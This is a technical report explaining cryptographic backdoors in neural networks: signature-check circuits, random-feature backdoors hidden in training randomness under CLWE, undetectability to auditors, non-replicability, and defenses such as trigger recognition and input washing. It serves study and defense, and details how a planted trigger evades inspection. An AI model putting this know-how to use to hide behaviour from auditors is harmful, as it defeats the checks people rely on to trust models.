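# Cryptographic backdoors in neural networks that remain undetectable with full access to the weights

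## What an undetectable backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that lets someone who holds a secret change or control the model's output on inputs of their choice. Security researchers have planted backdoors in neural networks for years, and other researchers have built tools to find them. Until recently both sides worked mostly by trial and error: a new tool caught the known backdoors, and then somebody built one that got past the tool. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that for some kinds of network this contest has an end, and that the searcher loses. In those cases no practical test can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, even if the tester reads every weight. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, the plan of how they connect, they are the whole model.)

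*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests the model on past applications it had withheld from the firm, finds the promised accuracy, and starts using it. But the firm has built the model so that a tiny change to any refused application, such as to the last few digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. Only the firm can work out the change, and it sells this service to customers.

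The bank's accuracy test had almost no chance of catching the backdoor, because it samples applications from ordinary customers, who will almost never make the edit by accident. If one application in 10²⁴ contains the edit, even a test on a billion applications will almost certainly miss it.

Whether a more careful bank could detect a backdoor depends partly on what it can see. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two kinds of buyer. The first has no expertise, so it hands over its data and tests the returned model as a sealed box. This buyer has *query access*, meaning it can only choose inputs and see outputs. The second knows exactly which network and training method it wants but lacks the computers, and it examines the finished weights closely. This buyer has *weight access*, meaning it can see the full description of the model.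 This report calls either buyer an *auditor*, someone who must decide whether a model contains a backdoor.

### The cryptography behind the proofs

Each result uses a number n, the security parameter, which sets the size of the problem and can be thought of as the length of the secret in bits. An algorithm, which may make random choices, is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A running time of n³ qualifies, but 2ⁿ does not, since every extra bit doubles the work. A probability is *negligible* if, as n grows, it ends up below 1/n, 1/n², and one over every other fixed power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. If an attempt has a negligible chance of success, an efficient algorithm can repeat it as many times as its running time allows and its overall chance will still be negligible. Both definitions describe growth as n increases,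 but a real model has one fixed size, so estimating how many years an attack on it would take requires a separate calculation.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that no efficient algorithm can take a typical output and find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still open in June 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*. Most theorems about undetectable backdoors therefore assume that some particular problem is hard.

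A *digital signature* scheme has two keys. The signer keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. With the signing key, the signer can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone who has the verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on messages they picked themselves. Any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme. (The people overlap here: Goldwasser and two colleagues built the first signature scheme with a full security proof, in 1988, as Quanta Magazine recounts.)

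A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. It too can be built from any one-way function. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 256, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length, a tiny fraction. Someone with unlimited time could list all the outputs and check whether a given string is among them, but an efficient algorithm can't.

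To make "can't tell" precise, take two distributions P and Q and an algorithm that receives one sample and answers yes or no. Its *advantage* is the gap between its probabilities of answering yes on a sample from P and on a sample from Q. P and Q are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage.

With unlimited computing power, the largest advantage any test can reach is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01, and someone who sees a single toss and guesses which coin it was can be right at most 50.5% of the time. The pseudorandom generator's outputs and truly random strings are at distance almost exactly 1, the maximum, yet they are computationally indistinguishable.

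### Train, Backdoor, Activate

The definition that the field uses comes from Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. It has three algorithms, all efficient:

- Train takes samples of labelled data and outputs a classifier h. This is the *honest training procedure*, the one a clean model is supposed to come from.
- Backdoor takes samples of the same kind and outputs a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the *backdoor key*.
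- Activate takes an input x and the backdoor key and outputs a new input x′, within some fixed small distance of x, such that h̃ gives x′ the opposite label to x.

The new input x′ is called a *trigger*. In another version, for models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder chooses whether to push the output to −1 or to 1.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if the models produced by Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those produced by Train, whatever the data distribution. Backdoor can use any method, including poisoning the data, editing weights by hand, or ignoring Train altogether, as long as its models meet this condition. The backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise an auditor could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary inputs.

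The strength of the definition depends on what the auditor receives. Under query access, the auditor can submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. Under weight access, the auditor gets the full model. In the lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the auditor also gets the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker form as well, for an auditor who learns only averages such as the overall error rate. The bank in the opening example was this kind of auditor, since it looked at a single accuracy figure.

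*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberately crude backdoor that shows how much an auditor's type of access matters. The firm picks a password, say 128 random bits, and writes it into the model. If the least significant bits of an application contain the password, the model gives the answer encoded next to it; otherwise, it classifies the application normally. An auditor who can only query the model has a chance below one in 10²⁶ of hitting the password in a trillion applications, but an auditor with access to the weights can open the file and read it.

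So far "undetectable" has meant *computationally undetectable*, meaning that no efficient auditor does noticeably better than guessing. A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if the distributions of clean and backdoored models are so close in total variation distance that even an auditor with unlimited computing power barely does better than guessing. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) achieve this for one class of networks, and the undetectability part of their result needs no unproved assumption.

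Statistical undetectability is a stronger guarantee than computational undetectability in some respects but weaker in one. Bogdanov and his co-authors only require the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks to shrink to zero as the network grows, and they give a quick test whose advantage is of the order of √(m/n), where the first layer reduces n numbers to m. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is a tenth, ignoring constants. This advantage vanishes as n/m grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. The test is nearly useless to an auditor with a single model, but one who could collect a thousand such models from the same trainer, each made with fresh randomness, could pool the results into a fairly confident verdict.

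### Undetectable compared with what?

The definition compares two distributions of models, so no single file is "undetectable" in itself, and the word has meaning only relative to a specified honest training procedure. Much of the disagreement about what these theorems imply comes from overlooking this.

The firm in the password example can hide the password k by storing s = G(k) in the model instead, where G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. The model applies G to the last 128 bits of each application. If the result equals s, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it classifies the application as usual. Someone who reads the weights can find s but can't efficiently compute k from it.

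Suppose the bank ordered a model with a specified architecture, trained on specified data by a specified method, with nothing added. If an auditor opens the file and finds a comparison with a stored string, the backdoor is trivial to detect, because no such training run would produce that comparison.

Now suppose the firm's published procedure also puts such a comparison in every model it ships, with a string s drawn uniformly at random (the firm might describe it as a serial number). A random s is an output of G with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so an honest model almost certainly has no input that makes the comparison succeed, and therefore no trigger. Relative to this new procedure, the backdoor is undetectable even with full access to the weights, and the file the auditor just rejected looks like all the others.

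To prove that the backdoor is undetectable, suppose an efficient auditor could tell the firm's honest models from its backdoored ones. Given a 256-bit string of unknown origin, we could put it in place of s in an otherwise ordinary model and give the model to the auditor. The model is honest if the string is truly random and backdoored if G generated it. The auditor could therefore distinguish G's outputs from random strings with the same advantage, which contradicts the assumption that G is a pseudorandom generator. Cryptographers call such an argument a *reduction* because it shows that anyone who succeeds at the audit can also solve a problem believed to be hard. Most proofs in this subject follow the same pattern.

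A sensible bank would refuse to buy from the firm with the serial numbers, and nothing in the theorem prevents this. The theorem rules out an auditor who accepts the honest models *and* rejects the backdoored ones, but not an auditor who rejects both. The practical importance of an undetectability theorem therefore depends on how much a buyer would lose by rejecting everything the honest procedure produces, which in the serial-number case is nothing.

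The published results sit at different points on this scale. In the weight-access constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, Train is a learning algorithm that others had published and used long before. The attacker runs it faithfully on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To be safe by refusing models, an auditor would have to refuse every model trained with that algorithm. Kalavasis and colleagues cover far more kinds of training, but their baseline is an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which the developer trains the model by any method, scrambles it with indistinguishability obfuscation, and then releases it. This cryptographic tool makes any two equally long programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. They argue that a firm might well do this to protect its trade secrets and its customers' data. Bogdanov and colleagues object that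 the honest models are contrived, because even they must contain obfuscated circuits.

That complaint predates the work of Kalavasis and his co-authors. In 2021, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon showed how to make a model that fits its training data and gets nearly everything else wrong, yet can't be distinguished from a good one. Goldwasser and her co-authors replied that these models were obfuscated programs, unlike anything that natural training produces, and so not undetectable in their sense. Kalavasis and his co-authors in effect accept the point and make obfuscation part of the honest procedure. This resolves the complaint formally, but whether it does so for a buyer depends on whether anyone ships models that way.

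For an already trained network, it isn't clear what the honest distribution would be. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) choose the given weights plus random noise too small to change any classification.

If Train uses no randomness, an auditor with the weights, the training data and enough compute can rerun it and compare the two files bit by bit. Any backdoor in the weights would show up as a difference. An undetectable backdoor therefore needs an honest training procedure that can produce different weights from the same data. This is one way to see why Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that any theorem will cover weight access for every training procedure. Under query access, however, a backdoor built from digital signatures works for every training procedure.

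### How this differs from adversarial examples

Even without a backdoor, a small, well-chosen alteration to an ordinary input can change a neural network classifier's answer. Researchers have known this since 2013 and call such inputs adversarial examples. A backdoor trigger looks much the same from outside, which raises the question of what an attacker gains by planting a backdoor.

There are geometric reasons to expect adversarial examples in any classifier with many input coordinates, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain one. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent random bits, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. Talagrand's inequality then implies that at least 98% of all inputs are within 300 bit flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. (For n bits, the number of flips needed grows like √n.) The argument covers most inputs, perhaps not all, and it assumes that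 the bits are independent, which is not true of photographs or loan applications. It shows that these misclassified inputs exist but doesn't give a way to find them.

Anyone who has the model, including an auditor or a thief, can search for adversarial examples just as the firm that trained it can. The holder of a backdoor key doesn't need to search, because the Activate algorithm computes a trigger directly for essentially any input. The change to the input is also smaller. In the random-feature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, its size is about dᵋ for inputs with d coordinates, where ε can be any small positive number, compared with roughly √d for adversarial examples that arise naturally. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the backdoor's change has a size of about 10, compared with about 100 for a natural adversarial example.

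The most important difference for auditing is that a backdoor can be present where adversarial examples should be absent. Suppose a training method is proven to produce perfectly robust models, meaning models with no adversarial examples. If that method admits an undetectable backdoor, then there are models in which *every* input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient auditor can tell them from the robust ones. In that case, no efficient general test can certify robustness by examining only the finished model, because the test would have to tell the two apart. Certification would need another approach, such as watching the training.

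### What the key is worth

Undetectability alone doesn't guarantee that only the key holder can use the backdoor. In the version of the bank example with the stored string s, every trigger ends in the same 128 bits. A customer who buys one edited application can read off this password, reuse it in later applications, and sell it to others, so the firm would soon lose its business.

A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two kinds of outsider, who both try to find two inputs that lie close together and get different labels. The first kind has the backdoored model and can also submit inputs of their choice and receive the activated versions. The second kind has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient outsider of the first kind, there is one of the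 second kind who succeeds just as often, up to a negligible difference. Outsiders may not hand back a trigger they received, because they could then succeed trivially by pairing it with a new ordinary input close to it.

The 2026 lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu use a different, simpler condition, under which an outsider who holds only the backdoored model can't efficiently find a working change at all. This condition doesn't cover customers who have already bought triggers. It also fails for any model with ordinary adversarial examples that are close enough and easy enough to find, even though the backdoor didn't create them. The comparative definition avoids both problems.

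Non-replicability and undetectability are independent. The random-feature backdoors of 2022 are undetectable under weight access, but they are replicable because Activate only adds the key to the input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the edit can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor is non-replicable because the edit includes a signature on the particular application, which doesn't work on any other, but someone who reads the weights can see that the model is checking signatures.

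Bogdanov and colleagues ask a more quantitative question: how much better does the key holder do than everybody else? They study a mirror image of the usual trigger. In place of two nearby inputs with different outputs, their key holder produces two different inputs that the model maps to almost the same output. *Backdoor strength* is then a ratio:

strength = (smallest output gap that any efficient outsider can reach) ÷ (largest output gap that the key holder ever has to accept)

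If the key holder always gets the two outputs to within 0.001 of each other, and no efficient outsider ever gets below 0.1, the strength is 100. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives no advantage by this measure. If the measure included outsiders with unlimited time, no backdoor would have a strength above 1, because they could find the key by trying every candidate.

Bogdanov and his co-authors report that the random-feature backdoor of 2022, the first proved undetectable to someone with access to the weights, has a strength below one. This means that an outsider who has never seen the key can efficiently do better than the person who planted the backdoor, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 theorem is still correct, since it covers only whether the tampering can be detected. But nobody had yet proved that this construction gives the trainer unique power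 over the model.

### Four different jobs for a defender

"Detecting backdoors" can mean several things, and the impossibility theorems have very different implications for each. The bank's model with the stored string s is simple enough to illustrate every meaning. The example assumes the worst case for the bank, in which the honest procedure includes a random serial number.

The bank may want to know *whether the model has a backdoor*. The definition of undetectability concerns this question, and in this example no efficient auditor can answer it.

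A defender may want to find a *trigger*, an input that activates the backdoor. This is at least as hard as detecting the backdoor, provided that honest models have no triggers, because a working trigger proves that the model is backdoored. It can also be harder. With the signature backdoor, someone reading the weights can see the verification step and be sure that something is wrong, yet still be unable to produce an input that activates the backdoor.

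The defender may instead try only to *recognise a trigger when it arrives*, which is a job where it also has the suspicious input to examine. In the example this is easy, even though the previous two jobs are hopeless, because the bank can run each application through the comparison with s, and if the comparison succeeds, somebody is using a password. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this job because undetectable backdoors already rule out flagging a model without a particular input in hand. If the attacker can choose the trigger freely, a symmetry between the clean function and the altered one defeats every defender, so in the paper's version the trigger is chosen at random and the attacker must use it.

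Finally, the bank may only want to *remove the backdoor*, without learning whether there was one. It can overwrite the last 128 bits of every application with fresh random bits before the model sees them. This erases any password there, and the bank loses nothing as long as those bits carried no information about the customer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which works without a microscope and does no harm if the hands were already clean. They distinguish global removal, which turns the suspect model into a complete clean one, from local removal, which only produces a clean answer for a single input and can take much less work. Both require some knowledge about the true labels that the model was supposed to learn. In the bank's case, that knowledge was the belief that the last 128 bits of an application have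 no bearing on whether the customer will repay.

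## A backdoor that queries cannot find but the weights reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general 2022 construction works on any classifier, however its owner trained it, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. It leaves the classifier unchanged and runs a small checking circuit beside it. On almost every input the check fails, and the output is the classifier's own answer. When the check succeeds, the circuit replaces that answer with the one the key holder wants.

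### The checksum version

A simple version of the circuit needs no cryptography. The input is a list of d numbers. The attacker divides the positions in the list into n groups, where n is much smaller than d, and draws a secret string v of n random bits, one per group. In each group, the circuit counts the numbers that are zero or positive and records a 1 if the count is odd and a 0 if it is even. The check succeeds only if all n recorded bits match v. When it succeeds, the model outputs the sign of the number at a position the attacker fixed in advance.

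Suppose an application consists of 12 numbers in three groups of four, and v is 101. If the groups contain 3, 3 and 2 non-negative numbers, the results are 1, 1 and 0, so the second and third are wrong. Flipping the sign of one number in each of those two groups makes the check succeed. At most n flips are needed, plus one more to set the output, and on average half the groups are already right. Because only signs need to change, the attacker can keep the edit small by flipping the number nearest zero in each group.

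Such a circuit is routine to build from neurons. A perceptron is a neuron that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes "and". Other weights and thresholds give "or" and "not", and these three operations are enough to build any logical circuit. The backdoored model is therefore still a neural network, with some extra neurons.

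The checksum protects its secret badly. Anyone who reads the weights sees both the circuit and v, and can start making triggers at once. A customer who knows the grouping can also learn v from a single trigger, because the parities of its groups are the entries of v. Even without knowing the grouping, a customer can combine three triggers into a fourth by making each position non-negative exactly when an odd number of the three are non-negative there. Each group then has parity vᵢ + vᵢ + vᵢ, which equals vᵢ modulo 2. With roughly d sufficiently varied triggers, a customer can recover the whole condition using linear algebra.

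### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The full construction keeps the circuit's role but has it verify a digital signature. The attacker treats the input as a string of bits in three parts: w, which is most of the application; a single bit y; and σ, a block of n bits, where n is now the length of a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored model h̃ is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

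The model contains the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To activate the backdoor on an input, the holder of the signing key sets y to 0 for an output of 1, or to 1 for an output of −1. They then sign (w, y) and replace σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the new input is within a Euclidean distance of √(n + 1) of the original.

For a 512-bit signature, that means up to 513 changed bits and a distance of at most about 22.6. The last few digits of a loan amount couldn't hold the signature, since 512 bits correspond to about 154 decimal digits. The construction needs long inputs with many bits that can change unnoticed, so it suits photographs better than loan applications.

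The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is non-replicable and undetectable under query access. It holds for every training procedure because the proof uses no property of h. The Backdoor algorithm runs Train and adds the check to its output. The assumption is about as weak as a cryptographic assumption can be. According to Quanta Magazine, all cryptographic protocols rely on one-way functions, so the backdoor is possible if any cryptography is.

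### What a trillion queries can find

Suppose an auditor can query a model that is either h or h̃ and has to work out which. The two models give the same output on every input that fails the check, so the auditor cannot tell them apart until a query passes it.

Any particular input passes the checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the attacker's random choice of v. With n = 128, this is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, the same as the odds of guessing the 128-bit password in the earlier example. At a billion queries a second, an auditor would need more than 10²¹ years for an even chance of finding an input that passes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as n = 2,048, though the attacker may then have to change 2,049 numbers. At that size, a trillion queries have at most about a 3 in 10⁶⁰⁵ chance of success.

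Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help an auditor, because until the first hit those answers are exactly the ones h would have given, and h has nothing to do with v. Like a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right, the backdoor gives no sign that a query is close. In general, if two systems behave identically unless some event occurs, nobody can distinguish them with an advantage greater than the probability of that event. Pointcheval calls this Shoup's lemma in slides on security proofs.

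For the checksum, this bound needs no unproved assumption and holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power between queries. The checksum already hides the backdoor from queries, so the signature's purpose is to stop people who can see more than the model's answers from making triggers.

With the signature, the chance of a hit depends on how hard it is to forge one. Suppose some efficient auditor had a noticeable chance of submitting an input that passes the check. A forger who has only the verification key could then proceed as follows:

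1. Train a classifier h with Train and attach a check that uses the verification key.
2. Run the auditor on this model and answer its queries.
3. Test every query with the verification key, and keep the first one that passes.

That query contains a valid signature, which the forger obtained without the signing key. If the signature scheme is secure, this happens only with negligible probability, so by Shoup's lemma the auditor's advantage is negligible too. The same argument shows that h̃ is as accurate as h, up to a negligible difference. If ordinary test data had a noticeable chance of passing the check, drawing test data would be a way to forge signatures.

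The forger built the whole model and could have given the auditor its weights. An efficient auditor who has every weight of h̃ therefore still can't find an input on which h̃ and h differ.

### Why buying triggers doesn't help

The scheme must stay secure against a customer who has bought many triggers and so holds many valid signatures. The usual security guarantee only ensures that the customer can't sign a *new* message. They might still be able to turn a valid signature on (w, y) into a different valid signature on the same (w, y), which would give them a new trigger. The theorem therefore uses *strongly unforgeable* signatures, which rule this out and also exist if one-way functions do.

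The definition of non-replicability compares an outsider who can request triggers with one who has only the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the requests don't help by showing how the second outsider can imitate the first. The second outsider generates a new pair of keys, finds the verification key in the model, replaces it with the new one, and runs the first outsider's method on the altered model. Whenever the method requires a trigger, the second outsider makes one with the new signing key.

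Suppose the method outputs two nearby inputs with different labels. Neither can contain a valid new signature, because that would be a forgery, and the rules forbid returning a trigger that the method received. The difference in labels must therefore come from the underlying classifier h. The same pair then works on the original model, and the second outsider has found it without seeing any real triggers.

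### Inputs that are not bits

The lock stays silent only if the circuit treats its input as bits. Many modern networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They respond gradually and accept any real numbers. In the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir gives a small example of the danger. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1 at the input 101 and 0 at the other seven combinations of three bits. An auditor who can submit only bits, and who faces such a function with n inputs, needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries to find the secret combination. (If the auditor could submit quantum superpositions of inputs, about 2^(n/2) would do.)

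With real-valued inputs, n queries are enough to recover the secret. The auditor sets every coordinate to 0.5, raises one of them by n, and looks at the output. A positive output means the secret has a 1 in that position, and an output of zero means it has a 0. Each query reveals one bit, so a 128-bit secret takes 128 queries.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose proof for the signature backdoor allows only zeros and ones as inputs. The checksum circuit is safe because it first reduces each number to its sign, which removes any gradual response. But ReLUs can't reproduce a perfectly sharp threshold, and a signature scheme that is secure on bits might accept a "signature" made of fractions when it is built from ReLUs.

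In a paper with the same title as Shamir's talk, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used such inputs to attack a straightforward ReLU version of the standard cipher AES-128 and succeeded every time. They also give a general repair that adds a fixed number of layers and forces the output to zero whenever any input lies in the ambiguous middle range between 0 and 1. Shamir argues that the repair is provably sound for signature checks, because anyone who finds a real-valued signature that passes could also find a genuine one made of bits.

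That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the repair fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the key of the repaired AES-128 in 128 queries. Greater numerical precision didn't prevent the attack. An extra step that forces every input into the range from 0 to 1 does, but it is not known whether the whole construction is secure in finite precision. A signature check, unlike this cipher, contains no secret key to extract, so an attacker would have to solve the different problem of forging a signature.

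### Reading the weights

An auditor who inspects the weights can see a verification circuit beside the classifier, with the verification key inside it, and a switch connecting the two. Ordinary training would not produce this structure, so inspection can reveal a backdoor that 10³⁸ queries might miss.

The auditor can remove the switch, which restores h exactly. As with the stored string s, the bank can also run applications through the check to catch triggers. Here, only someone with the signing key could have made an application that passes.

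The auditor can't produce a trigger, and so can't show the backdoor working. If the firm denies that the circuit does any harm, the auditor can explain from the network's structure that a valid signature would change the answer, but can't turn a refused application into an approval. An audit that counts only elicited bad behaviour would pass this model, even though the circuit responsible is visible in the weights.

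In the slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan says a backdoor should provide this gap between the key holder and everyone else. The slides present it as an open question whether a classifier can have such a backdoor that also stays hidden from someone who reads its weights. Kalavasis and colleagues hide a signature check by obfuscating the entire network, but the backdoored network is indistinguishable only from models made by an honest procedure that also obfuscates them.

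Without obfuscation, an attacker can at least make the circuit less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one signature scheme fits in a network only four layers deep, so adding it to a deeper classifier doesn't increase the depth. The scheme relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A valid signature is a string of zeros and ones that solves linear equations modulo a number q. Such equations are easy to solve in general but hard when the solution must consist of zeros and ones.

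The first layer multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature. The second layer computes the difference z between the two sides of each equation, and then sin(πz/q), which is close to zero exactly when z is close to a multiple of q. The third layer tests whether each result is small enough, and the fourth tests whether all of them passed.

Goldwasser and colleagues think that such a network looks more natural than one with an arbitrary verification program attached, but they say they can't formalise this or prove the backdoor undetectable. One obvious reason to doubt that it is undetectable is that a layer of sine functions would stand out in a classifier that otherwise contains only ReLUs.

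### A trial on image classifiers

The 2022 work contains no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built and tested a version for images. They attached a signature check to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and hid a short message and its signature in the least significant bits of some pixels. They used images from CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand classes.

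| Images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, clean model | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |

People can't see the difference between the original and altered pictures. The 0.80% accuracy is far below the 10% that guessing would achieve on ten classes, because the hidden message includes the correct label and the circuit uses it to promote a wrong one. These figures are for 64-byte signatures. The 2,420-byte signatures from a scheme designed to resist quantum computers gave the same result on ImageNet but didn't fit into the CIFAR-10 pictures.

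The trial departs from the theorem in two ways that weaken the backdoor. The first is that the theorem's auditor sees only outputs, while a real auditor could also time them. Extracting and checking the longer signatures took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify a picture. The program has to check every picture for a signature, so an auditor who timed the answers might notice the delay.

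Ngo and colleagues also change what the attacker signs. In the 2022 construction, the signature covers the rest of the input, so it is useless on any other input. In their attack, it covers only the label and a text that the attacker chooses, so someone with one trigger could apparently copy its hidden bits into another picture and activate the backdoor again. Their paper repeats the proof of non-replicability, but that proof doesn't apply to a signature that is independent of the picture.

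Ngo and colleagues also tested honest uses for the same kind of check, which a dishonest firm could cite as an innocent reason for having one. In their watermarking test, the owner assigned arbitrary labels to 100 pictures of handwritten digits. With valid signatures, the model reproduced all of these labels. Without them, it matched 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. In another test, users without a valid key got answers no better than chance. In the last test, for tracing leaks, each of 100 simulated customers received a copy with its own secret labels. Every copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other customer's.

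All three uses require that outsiders have only query access, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. This is a problem for the watermark, which is meant to identify a stolen model, because a thief who has the model file can find the check and remove it. Even a rival with only query access can escape the watermark by training a new model on the original's answers.

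## Backdoors hidden in the random numbers used for training

An auditor who can see the weights can detect the signature backdoor because the trainer has to add a circuit that honest training would not produce. The random-feature constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by adding no circuit. The trainer trains the model exactly as the client asked, except that it draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient auditor can detect this change, even with every weight and the training data.

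### Learning with random cosines

The algorithm is called random Fourier features, and Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced it in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. For each neuron, the trainer draws a vector g of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), where d is the number of coordinates in an input. The trainer also draws a number b, the phase, uniformly between 0 and 1. On an input x, the neuron outputs

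cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This output is a *feature* of x. The numbers g and b never change again. Training only chooses the output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) ),

where sgn gives 1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one.

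With enough untrained features, the network approximates a *kernel method*, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. Kernel methods are slow on large data sets, but fitting m output weights is quick. The trainer can fit these weights with any method for linear classifiers, including methods that certify robustness to small changes in the features. None of these fitting methods interferes with the backdoor, which acts on the features.

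### Half a turn changes every sign

Think of ⟨g, x⟩ + b as a number of turns around a circle. A whole turn leaves the cosine unchanged and half a turn reverses it, so cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt). If a change to the input adds a whole number plus one half to every neuron's turns, every feature changes sign, and so does their weighted sum. Here is a network with three neurons:

| Output weight | Turns before | Feature before | Added turns | Turns after | Feature after |
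|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | 3.60 | −0.81 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | −1.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.35 | −0.59 |

The weighted sum is 0.82 before the change and −0.82 after it, so the answer flips from 1 to −1. Other output weights would give a different sum, but its sign would change in the same way.

The backdoor key is a vector ω whose inner product with every gᵢ is close to a whole number plus one half. To make a trigger, Activate simply adds the key: x′ = x + ω. Since ⟨g, x + ω⟩ = ⟨g, x⟩ + ⟨g, ω⟩, the same ω works on essentially every input, whatever the input is. (Adding it a second time flips the answer back.)

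When a vector g is drawn honestly, its inner product with a given ω has about a 2% chance of landing within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the chance that this happens for all 1,000 neurons is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. The trainer therefore picks ω first and then draws each g so that its inner product with ω is close to a half-integer.

An approximate fit is enough. If each inner product misses its half-integer by at most τ, each feature misses exact reversal by at most 2πτ. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the weighted sum is then off by at most 2πτ√m, and the answer flips whenever the original sum was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum is never closer to zero than one over some fixed power of m, and they choose τ small enough to keep the error below that bound. An input very near the decision boundary might not flip, but an ordinary search for adversarial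 examples would work there.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

An auditor with the weights sees all the vectors g. They lie on thin parallel sheets, spaced evenly along the direction of ω, instead of spreading out smoothly. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The stripes would be obvious in a two-dimensional plot, but in a hundred dimensions, an auditor who doesn't know the direction sees what looks like an ordinary round cloud from almost every angle.

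The evidence that efficient algorithms can't find the direction comes from Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, who introduced a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Its parent, Learning With Errors, asks for the solution of linear equations modulo a number q when each equation contains a small error, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on it. In the continuous version, a sample consists of a vector y of n independent standard normal numbers, together with

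z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here u is a secret vector of length 1, γ sets how quickly z cycles as y moves in the direction of u, e is a small random error with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. If γ = 20 and ⟨y, u⟩ = 0.537, the product is 10.74, so z is 0.74 plus the error. The task is to distinguish such pairs (y, z) from pairs in which z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y.

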